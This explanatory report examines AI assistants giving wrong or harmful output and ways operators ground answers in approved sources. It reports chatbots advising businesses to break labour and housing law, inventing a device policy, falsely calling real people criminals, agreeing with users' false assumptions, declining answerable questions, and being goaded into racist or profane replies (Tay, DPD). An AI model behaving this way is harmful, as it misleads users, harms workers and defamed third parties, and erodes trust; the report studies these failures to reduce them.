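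Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, announced that month that he would close the chatbot to save money, calling it "functionally unusable". He said it cost around half a million dollars and admitted that saving this would do little to close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, about 22 months after reporters showed that it was advising businesses to break the law.

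### An airline, a software company and a salt substitute

Companies' customer service chatbots have also given wrong guidance. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A link in the reply led to Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

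In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed the company's support address and got a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Sam was an AI system, and no such policy existed. Other users read about the reply on Reddit, and several said they were cancelling. A co-founder of the company apologised, said a change to login security had probably caused the problem, and promised to label AI replies to support emails. The invented policy probably did more damage than the login fault, because customers who might have waited for a fix believed the company had chosen to restrict them.

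In 2025, doctors in Washington state described a more serious case in the *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man wanted to stop eating chloride, one of the two components of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital.

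The doctors never saw his conversation, so they can't be sure what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that the context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have asked about food and received a correct answer about chemistry.

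### How an assistant gets a rule wrong

New York City never explained MyCity's wrong answers in detail, but some causes are likely. Two of the three chatbot answers in the table would have been right in much of the United States, because no federal law makes private businesses accept cash and many states let landlords refuse housing vouchers. A model trained on text from the whole country will therefore tend to answer yes to both questions. To answer correctly, it needs the New York rule in its context window, and the rule won't be there if the search misses the right page or the rule is on another agency's website. The auditors' experience with the summer camp question suggests that small changes in wording were enough to make the system miss information.

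The assistant may also find an outdated page. New York City's minimum wage rose from $15 to $16 an hour on 1 January 2024. If the index still held a page from December 2023 with the old rate, an employer who followed the assistant's answer would underpay ten full-time staff by about $400 a week in total. The old page would look as official as the new one, and an employer who checked the link under the answer would see the same wrong rate.

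Sometimes the assistant has the right page but misreads it, as may happen with the rules on tips. New York restaurants can count part of a waiter's tips towards the minimum wage, which is called a tip credit. In 2024 they could pay $10.65 an hour if tips made up the other $5.35. A model that summarises this rule carelessly could turn it into permission to take a share of the tips, although waiters keep all their tips under a tip credit.

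A question can also contain a false assumption. Suppose a café owner asks, "How many days' notice do I have to give customers before I stop accepting cash?" The question calls for a number of days, and a model may well give one, whereas a city official would explain that the café must keep accepting cash. Models also tend to agree with what users seem to believe, partly because people who score answers during training often prefer agreement.

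In the Cursor case, the assistant seems to have invented a policy where none existed. The company had no policy on multiple devices for it to find, but many software companies do limit devices, so claiming such a limit was a plausible reply to the complaint. Requiring an approved source for each answer would help prevent this kind of error, but it would help less when the source is out of date or the assistant misreads it. In the bromide case, by contrast, the man may not have mentioned that he intended to eat the bromide. The doctors noted that when they queried ChatGPT themselves, it did not ask why they wanted to know, as they thought a medical professional would have done.

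### Wrong advice and advice to break the law

Most wrong advice harms the person who follows it. Moffatt lost money and some of Cursor's customers gave up a product they wanted, but none of them broke a law. The tenants' lawyer got another kind of wrong answer. A tenant who believed it would only have given up a right.

Advice to act unlawfully also harms people outside the conversation. A restaurant owner who took a share of the tips on MyCity's advice would be taking money from staff who had never used the chatbot. The owner would still owe them the money, and might face a penalty, because a chatbot's assurance doesn't change the law. An operator should count these errors separately when it tests an assistant, because an overall accuracy score gives a wrong answer about tips the same weight as a wrong answer about a trash collection day.

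### Who pays for bad advice

Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, and won in February 2024. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

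In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer brought a claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal over a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, and its own web page showed that the answer was wrong. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. The airline's argument would have left Moffatt with nobody to claim from, since a chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it. The argument would have been poor even if a human employee had given the answer, because companies are usually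 liable for what their staff tell customers.

Air Canada's better argument was that the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. This reasoning seems right for a clear answer to a simple question, but it might be less convincing if the chatbot had told Moffatt to confirm the rule before booking.

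The award was a modest C$812.02. Rivers accepted that the bereavement fare was $380 each way and found that, with taxes and charges, Moffatt should have paid C$979.48. The award covered the C$650.88 overpayment, plus interest and fees. Decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts, and Air Canada presented its case badly, claiming that its contract terms protected it but never producing them. Still, the tribunal's reasoning should apply equally to a modern assistant because it doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada did not explain.

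At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business, alluded to the Air Canada dispute and said, "That can't happen to government." He may have been right in one respect, because American courts are reluctant to hold governments liable for wrong advice. A shopkeeper fined for refusing cash on MyCity's advice would probably have had a weaker claim than Moffatt had against Air Canada.

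Moffatt's case is also harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Air Canada was describing its own fares, which it could easily have checked, whereas a company like OpenAI can't check every answer about medicine. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which may test how far such a company's responsibility goes, alleges that ChatGPT-4o repeatedly misdiagnosed Scott Winters and persuaded him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and might even kill him. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's public statements that the model had safeguards for users in a medical crisis. These are allegations, and the independent evidence is better in the bromide case, which involved no lawsuit.

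### False statements about real people

When an AI assistant falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person has usually never used the assistant, so the claim is for defamation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement to someone else and was at fault. Negligence is usually enough if the claimant is a private person, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

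Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, probably doesn't help AI developers much. Law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the law doesn't protect text an AI system generates itself. Developers have therefore relied mostly on ordinary defamation law.

They did so successfully in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open his link. After more prompts, it wrote a summary saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit didn't accuse him of this. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found this out in about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

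In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice, and that he had not shown any damage for which he could recover. The first ground depends heavily on who the reader was. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and had seen several warnings while he worked, but someone looking up a new neighbour might believe the same answer. The lack of damage is a safer defence for developers, because many false answers reach only one person, who never acts on them.

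Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case on both points. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled after reading on Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, though no government had ever sued it. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

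The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's case against Google much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. No court has yet ruled on whether Google defamed the company.

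Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025. He lists 22 false statements that he says its AI tools produced between August and October that year, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and participation in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google responded that his claims mostly concerned errors in Bard, an earlier chatbot, that it had dealt with in 2023. Google's response is hard to reconcile with the dates on his list. Starbuck had sued Meta over similar statements and settled that case in August 2025.

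In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), so Starbuck can now seek evidence from the company. The ruling is little indication of whether he will win, because Adams had to ask only whether he could conceivably do so. For that purpose, she accepted the AI's supposed admissions to Starbuck that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately designed it to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the AI thoroughly unreliable while relying on its statements. This is a good objection, since a model produces an admission in the same way as any other text, and this one probably had no access to usage records or its designers' motives.

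Starbuck's letters to Google are likely to matter more. He wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. To prove actual malice against a company, a claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl. The court has not seen Starbuck's letters, but if they listed the same falsehoods, and the responsible staff read them and did nothing, Google would lose its best defence.

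James Keene makes much the same argument in Illinois. Keene says he once worked for the FBI, and his story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. In the series, he is in prison when the FBI offers to release him if he moves to a maximum-security prison and gets a confession from a suspected serial killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained that month, and says Google privately apologised. He says an AI Overview again stated in June 2026 that he was serving life, this time naming a prison town in North Carolina. The software had probably confused him with the suspected killer. A judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an expanded version on 14 October.

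A German court has already gone further and held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overview. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the Overview confused two Munich publishers with other companies and described them as known for dubious business practices. The publishers formally demanded that Google stop, but it didn't correct the statements (ASIS International, 2026). Google argued that it was not responsible for the content, as a search engine often isn't for the pages it lists. The court rejected this because the Overview was more than a list of links, and ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal, according to *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026). For someone who mainly wants a false statement removed, an order like this may be more useful than a chance of damages several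 years later.

### The duty of accuracy

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025, noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

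A defamation claim would have been difficult, because Holmen was the only known reader. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data protection law that also applies in Norway, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, whether or not anyone else has seen it. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output, adjust the model and pay a fine. No decision appears to have been published yet.

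OpenAI has since given ChatGPT web search, and noyb accepted that the assistant no longer called Holmen a murderer but argued that the false information might remain inside the model. However, the model may never have stored any statement about Holmen and murder, and may have built the story from common patterns in crime reports. In that case there would be no false record to erase, though OpenAI could still be responsible for the output.

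The developers' best defence probably rests on the words "every reasonable step", because no known method makes a model accurate about everyone, and blocking a person's name also blocks true answers about them. But that defence covers only the first mistake. Once somebody has reported a particular falsehood, it is usually reasonable to expect the developer to stop the model from repeating it, even if that also blocks some useful answers. The American cases depend on much the same question, although a public figure there has to prove far more about what the company's staff knew.

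### What disclaimers achieve

In *Walters*, the warnings made it less reasonable for Riehl to believe the output and supported OpenAI's argument that it had been careful. In January 2026, Google likewise argued before a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026).

Other courts have been slower to accept this. In Keene's case, the court treated it as a disputed question of fact whether a disclaimer had appeared. In Starbuck's, Adams said she could not tell what any warning contained, how prominent it was or who had seen it. Google will have to produce that evidence, and a sentence in small grey type may do little to protect it.

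Google's argument is also hard to reconcile with the product's purpose. People read an AI Overview to get an answer without opening the pages beneath it, and Google puts it at the top of the results because it expects them to find it useful. If users didn't think the summaries conveyed facts, they would have little reason to read them. Tedone expects such disclaimers to lose force as people trust AI more and check it less.

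There is little evidence that general warnings change behaviour. Some users in the GOV.UK trials dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the government's name. If Wolf River's account is right, a customer gave up a $150,000 contract over an AI Overview despite any warning that came with it. A shopkeeper who followed a warning to double-check everything would have to read the rules on cash payments anyway, and so wouldn't need MyCity.

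A specific warning can do more. If the café owner's answer had ended with "Some cities require shops to accept cash, and I couldn't find New York's rule", the owner would have known what to look up. But an assistant can give such a warning only if it can tell which part of its answer lacks support. Even then, the warning reaches only the person who reads the answer, not other people it harms, such as the waiter who loses part of a tip or the man the answer calls a murderer.

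## Tying answers to approved sources

Grounding means requiring identified source documents to support an answer. MyCity drew on New York City's own web pages and still told employers to take workers' tips, so good documents aren't enough by themselves. The operator also has to control how the assistant finds the right passage, what it writes from that passage, and what it does when no document contains the answer.

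### Choosing documents and finding the right passage

The operator first decides which documents the assistant may use. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) relays an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade of a summary that drew on the open web. Google's AI Overview gave the cost of setting up a charity as £13 online or £40 by post, but registering a company had cost £100 online or £124 by post since 1 February 2026. Many charities aren't companies and don't pay this fee, so the right answer also depends on what kind of charity the user has in mind.

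An assistant restricted to official pages can still use old ones. The Government Digital Service filters GOV.UK pages by their metadata to favour authoritative and recent ones. It also weights search results by document type so that current guidance comes first. Canada is testing AI Answers, an assistant for federal government websites. According to the Canadian Digital Service (2025), it searches for official pages and downloads them when a user asks a question, instead of relying on stored copies, because their content changes often. The assistant can therefore use a correction as soon as it is published, but it can still repeat errors that nobody has corrected.

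Splitting pages into passages can also remove information a reader needs. "Send your return by 31 October" is misleading without the heading "Paper returns" above it, so GOV.UK Chat keeps each passage's headings and gives them to the model. Laws need more added context, because one section may depend on a definition or an exception many pages away. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a research tool called STARA that adds the relevant definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage of a statute.

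### Instructions and citations

Telling the model to answer only from the retrieved passages, as GOV.UK Chat's instructions do, doesn't stop it from drawing on its training. When *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave models too little evidence to answer a question, many wrote plausible answers that the evidence didn't support.

Citations let the user check an answer against its sources. A common method is to number the passages and have the model write a passage number after each statement. A program then turns the number into a link, so the model can't invent a web address, but it can still cite a real page that doesn't support its statement. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) calls such an answer misgrounded. It argues that these errors may be more dangerous than invented sources, because the user has to open, read and understand the source to find the error.

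### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a parent asks a council's assistant, "Our parents' association has a stall at the school fair. Do we need a licence to sell hot food?" Retrieval finds this passage on the council's website:

> Traders who sell hot food at an event need a street trading licence, which costs £45 a day. They must apply at least 10 working days before the event. Registered charities do not need a licence.

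The model drafts a reply: "Yes, you need a street trading licence. It costs £45 a day, and you must apply at least 10 days before the event."

A grounding checker is a program, often built on a second language model, that compares a draft like this with the passages. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes one that works in four steps:

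1. It splits the draft into sentences, and each sentence into claims that make sense on their own. The parent's answer contains three, about the need for a licence, the fee and the deadline. The program has to keep numbers, dates and words such as "not" or "may", because a claim can change its meaning without them. It does this step without access to the passages, so that they can't influence how it words the claims.
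2. It compares each claim with each part of the retrieved text, looking for support or contradiction.
3. It compares each claim again with all the retrieved text together, using the earlier results as hints about where to look.
4. It flags the whole answer if even one claim fails.

In the example, the licence and the fee match the passage. The deadline does not match, because 10 working days is normally two weeks, so a parent who applied 10 days before the fair would be too late. The system can then remove that claim, have the model write the answer again, or withhold the answer.

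A checker that gave the whole answer a single score might have overlooked the incorrect deadline among the correct statements. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues for checking each claim separately for this reason, and its program copies the claims word for word from the draft. If a model paraphrased them, it might correct "10 days" to "10 working days" without anyone noticing, and the checker would approve a claim that the draft never made.

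But a claim can pass every step and still mislead the parent. The council may have raised the fee to £60 in April and forgotten to update the page, or retrieval may have fetched a neighbouring council's page with similar rules. In both cases the draft agrees with the passage, so the checker approves it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) states this limit explicitly and defines grounding as support in the evidence the system received, not truth in the world.

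The draft's most important fault is that it leaves out the exemption for registered charities, which include many parents' associations. The checker would miss this too, because its four steps test only the claims in the draft. The operator could add a step that lists every condition and exception in the passage and looks for each one in the draft. This would catch the missing exemption, but it would make answers longer and would still miss an exception on a page that retrieval hadn't found.

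A separate check is needed to confirm that a document applies to the right place and date. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable unless the source has authority for the right jurisdiction, date and type of court. Part of this check is easy to automate if each page is labelled with the area it covers and the date of its last review. A program can then reject the neighbouring council's page, provided the assistant has asked where the fair is.

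### Legal research tools

Legal research tools were an early test of grounding because their makers had made strong claims for it. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't select only those with striking results. They scored the answers by hand in spring 2024, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main statements.

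| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which explains why so many of its answers were incomplete. Even with this narrow collection, nearly half of its other answers were hallucinated.

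Many errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a California decision as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was removing citations to overruled cases but leaving the text that relied on them. If so, this safeguard removed the citation a lawyer could have checked to find the error.

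These products have changed since, and a later comparison was more favourable to AI. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and lawyers working without AI on 200 questions from US law firms. Reviewers who didn't know which product gave each answer rated the AI products between 78 and 81 per cent for accuracy, and all four scored higher than the lawyers. The comparison didn't include Lexis or Westlaw, and companies could withdraw their product before publication. The questions also indicated which jurisdiction to search, which removes one of the most common causes of error. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average.

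Afane and colleagues tested that weakness in March 2026 with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58 per cent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 per cent. Answering yes every time would have scored 50 per cent. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed 71 per cent of existing laws. STARA scored 83 per cent, but it too confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions.

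The answer key was itself unreliable. Government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling it, yet STARA found self-employment programmes or laws in five states that they had missed. After the researchers corrected such omissions, STARA's score rose to 92 per cent. They made the corrections only for STARA, which some of them had helped to develop, so this score shouldn't be compared with those of the commercial tools. The omissions show that even a carefully prepared official source can have gaps, and an assistant that relied only on that source would repeat them.

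*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined two search methods with four models, asked 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code, and checked the answers claim by claim. Between 8 and 48 per cent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the model and search method. Small open models did worst, and GPT-5 with a keyword search did best.

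Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. On data protection law, the best system's answers averaged about 18 claims. Only 1.5 per cent of those claims were unsupported, but 20 per cent of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or 24 per cent. A shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong, but it may leave out an exception.

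Some of these results are hard to interpret. On the civil code, 8.3 per cent of the best system's answers reportedly contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, but 16.6 per cent contained a contradicted one. The first figure should include the second, so they can't come from the same judgements. The finding that questions with a false assumption produced many hallucinations is more plausible, since it is consistent with the example of the café owner's question about refusing cash.

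### Government assistants

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the British government's assistant rose from 76 per cent in the earliest tests to 90 per cent, judged by a mixture of experts and automated tools. In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope. The assistant now answers 88 per cent of such questions. If the accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, about 79 per cent of questions within its scope get an accurate answer, 9 per cent get an inaccurate one and 12 per cent get none.

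Not all of that 9 per cent is false, because the assessors required an answer to meet every standard for published guidance and often marked one down for covering only part of the question. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the assistant had handled more than 15,000 questions by May 2026, after its quiet release in March, and was performing as well as it had in the pilot.

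Canada's AI Answers scored higher than GOV.UK Chat, with 94, 95 and 96.7 per cent in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026. The Government of Canada (2025) counted 7,851 questions in total, and experts evaluated 30 per cent of them. The difference may reflect easier questions or more lenient scoring as much as a better assistant. Neither government has published test results with the grounding controls switched off, so the published results can't show how much of the accuracy comes from those controls and how much from better models.

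### Which control to improve first

A simple calculation can help an operator decide where to spend its effort. Suppose retrieval finds the right passage 90 per cent of the time, and the model then makes an error in 5 per cent of answers. When retrieval misses, the assistant abstains 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. The overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.045 + 0.04 = 8.5 per cent.

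Almost half of the wrong answers come from the 10% of questions where retrieval failed. The table shows the effect of halving one weakness at a time.

| Change | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Retrieval misses 5% instead of 10% | 90.25% | 3% | 6.75% |
| Model errs 2.5% of the time instead of 5% | 87.75% | 6% | 6.25% |
| Assistant answers after 20% of misses instead of 40% | 85.5% | 8% | 6.5% |

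Halving the model's own errors prevents the most wrong answers, by a small margin, while better retrieval gives the most users a right answer. With weaker retrieval, halving the wrong answers that follow a miss would prevent more errors. If the system found the right passage only 80 per cent of the time, this would remove 4 percentage points of error, compared with 2 for halving the model's own errors.

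A grounding checker could do better than any of these, depending on why the answers are wrong. If it caught 80 per cent of all wrong answers, it would reduce the error rate from 8.5 to 1.7 per cent. If half of the wrong answers accurately repeated an outdated page or another council's rules, and the checker passed all of those but caught 80 per cent of the rest, the rate would fall only to 5.1 per cent. The operator would then do better to spend any further money on improving the pages.

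### When to abstain

Let a right answer be worth *b* to the user and a wrong one cost *c*, and let abstaining be worth nothing. If the draft has a chance *p* of being right, giving it to the user is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The assistant should answer only if this is above zero:

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

A single confidence threshold for every subject will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. If a wrong answer about a library's opening hours does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer about a licence does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

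The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the answers it rates at 90 per cent are right. Suppose that on the licence question, where *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, an overconfident assistant rates a group of answers at 95 per cent when only 75 per cent are right. It gives them all, and their average value is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5, so users would have been better off with no answer. An underconfident assistant withholds answers that would have helped.

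Besides being calibrated, the score has to separate good answers from bad ones. An assistant that is right 85 per cent of the time could rate every answer at 85 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90 per cent it would never answer a licence question. The probabilities that a model assigns to its words are a poor substitute for such a score, because they partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase the same fact. A grounding checker's score leaves out the chance that the page is out of date. An operator can adjust either kind of score by comparing it with experts' marks on real questions, and should repeat this whenever the model or the documents change.

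Current models often fail to abstain when a question is unanswerable. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave ten models retrieved passages and questions, some of them unanswerable. A short scenario about a player introduced each question. On average, the models abstained on 50.9 per cent of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the figure rose to 57.4 per cent. The scenario often caused retrieval to fetch a related page that didn't contain the answer. Since ordinary users also describe their circumstances, tests that leave out such context probably make assistants look more cautious than they are.

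Better search can make abstention worse. Switching from keyword search to search based on meaning raised the accuracy of one of the models, Command A, from 64.8 to 69.5 per cent, but lowered its rate of correct abstention from 77.3 to 68.3 per cent. The second search probably returned more passages that looked relevant, which helped the model when an answer existed but also led it to answer when none did.

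Misleading passages are even harder to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and found that instructions to abstain failed with small models. The test is severe, because a model following an instruction to use only the passage has little basis for detecting the error. But the same problem arises when an official page lists an outdated fee.

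Models also sometimes decline to answer when the evidence is sufficient. *LIT-RAGBench* found this most often with Claude. An operator that measures only wrong answers will not notice these refusals, and could give a perfect score to an assistant that never answers.

### Partial answers and passing the question to a person

An assistant has options between a full answer and a refusal. GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question, and it now asks users to clarify ambiguous questions. In the school fair example, asking "Is your association a registered charity?" would have been more useful than either the draft or a refusal.

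An assistant can also pass the question to a member of staff. The chatbot on the Canada Revenue Agency's website answers general tax questions and is the first point of contact for chat with a live agent (*CRA's online chat services*). The Government Digital Service is working towards something similar, partly because some users in its pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal records.

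Whether passing a question to staff helps depends on how accurate they are. If their mistakes do as much harm as the assistant's, passing the question on is better than answering only if their chance of being right, *q*, is greater than the assistant's, *p*, even ignoring the wait. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports on 167 test calls to the agency in early 2025. Staff accurately answered only 17 per cent of general questions about individual taxes, and a little over half of those about benefits and business taxes. Callers waited 33 minutes on average to reach them. An assistant that was 70 per cent sure of a tax rule would have served most of these callers better by answering than by passing them on.

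Having staff involved does not mean that they check much of the AI's output. Britain's Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum claims for the officials who decide them. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that the department's experts had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July, and that samples from live use contained more errors than the pilot had.

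### Fixed answers

In the strictest form of grounding, staff write and approve a set of answers in advance, and the software only chooses which one fits the question. It can't invent a fee or drop an exemption from an approved answer. It can still choose a wrong or outdated answer, and it has no answer to questions that staff didn't foresee.

The Canada Revenue Agency's older chatbot, Charlie, worked from such scripts, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). When the auditor general's office asked it six tax questions, it got two right, while other publicly available AI tools got five right, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). Six questions are too few to measure either accurately, but the result suggests that approved wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer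 to the user's question.

Even a good set of fixed answers leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose a council's approved answers cover 60 per cent of the questions people ask, and the software picks the right one 97 per cent of the time. Suppose too that it declines every question outside the set, which is a generous assumption. The comparison below sets this system against the free-form assistant from the earlier calculation.

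| For every 1,000 questions | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers | 855 | 60 | 85 |
| Fixed answers | 582 | 400 | 18 |

The fixed answers avoid 67 wrong answers but give 273 fewer right ones. They are the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about four times (273 ÷ 67) as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true of questions about tips, medicines or eviction, but not of questions about opening hours. The council can use fixed answers for licences and fines and free-form answers for the rest, as long as the software that sorts the questions classifies a parent's question about a stall at the school fair as a licence question.

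## Offensive output

Comparing an answer with its sources does little to prevent abusive replies, because an insult usually contains no claim to check. Models learn insults from their training text, much of which comes from the internet. Refusal training and the operator's instructions normally make abusive replies very unlikely, but they can become likely again. The chatbot Lee Luda produced them because it drew its replies from a stock of real people's messages. In other cases the cause was users' behaviour, a software update, a badly chosen instruction or a long conversation.

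### Tay and DPD

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within 24 hours, users got it to praise Hitler and make other racist and antisemitic statements. Microsoft took it down and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft was already running a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some media called "nicer" or "kinder", according to Santa Clara University, but that experience may not have prepared the company for Twitter.

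Developers don't retrain most current assistants on conversations as they happen, so one user's abuse can't directly change the model that answers the next user. Abusive text can still reach the context window in other ways, as it did with Grok.

DPD, a parcel delivery company, had used AI in its British customer service chat for years. In January 2024, a customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel asked the chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. The chatbot did both, and after an expletive it wrote that it would be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing", Fortune (2024) reported. DPD immediately disabled the AI part of the chat and said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*.

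DPD's statement didn't identify what the update had changed. The update may have removed an instruction or filter that made the chatbot decline such requests. If so, it made the swearing possible, but nobody would have noticed until a customer asked for it. The University of Sydney (2026) blames the company for launching the chatbot without adequate oversight.

### Grok in July 2025

On the social network X, users can tag Grok in a post. The post goes into Grok's context window, and Grok replies publicly.

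On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend the company added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

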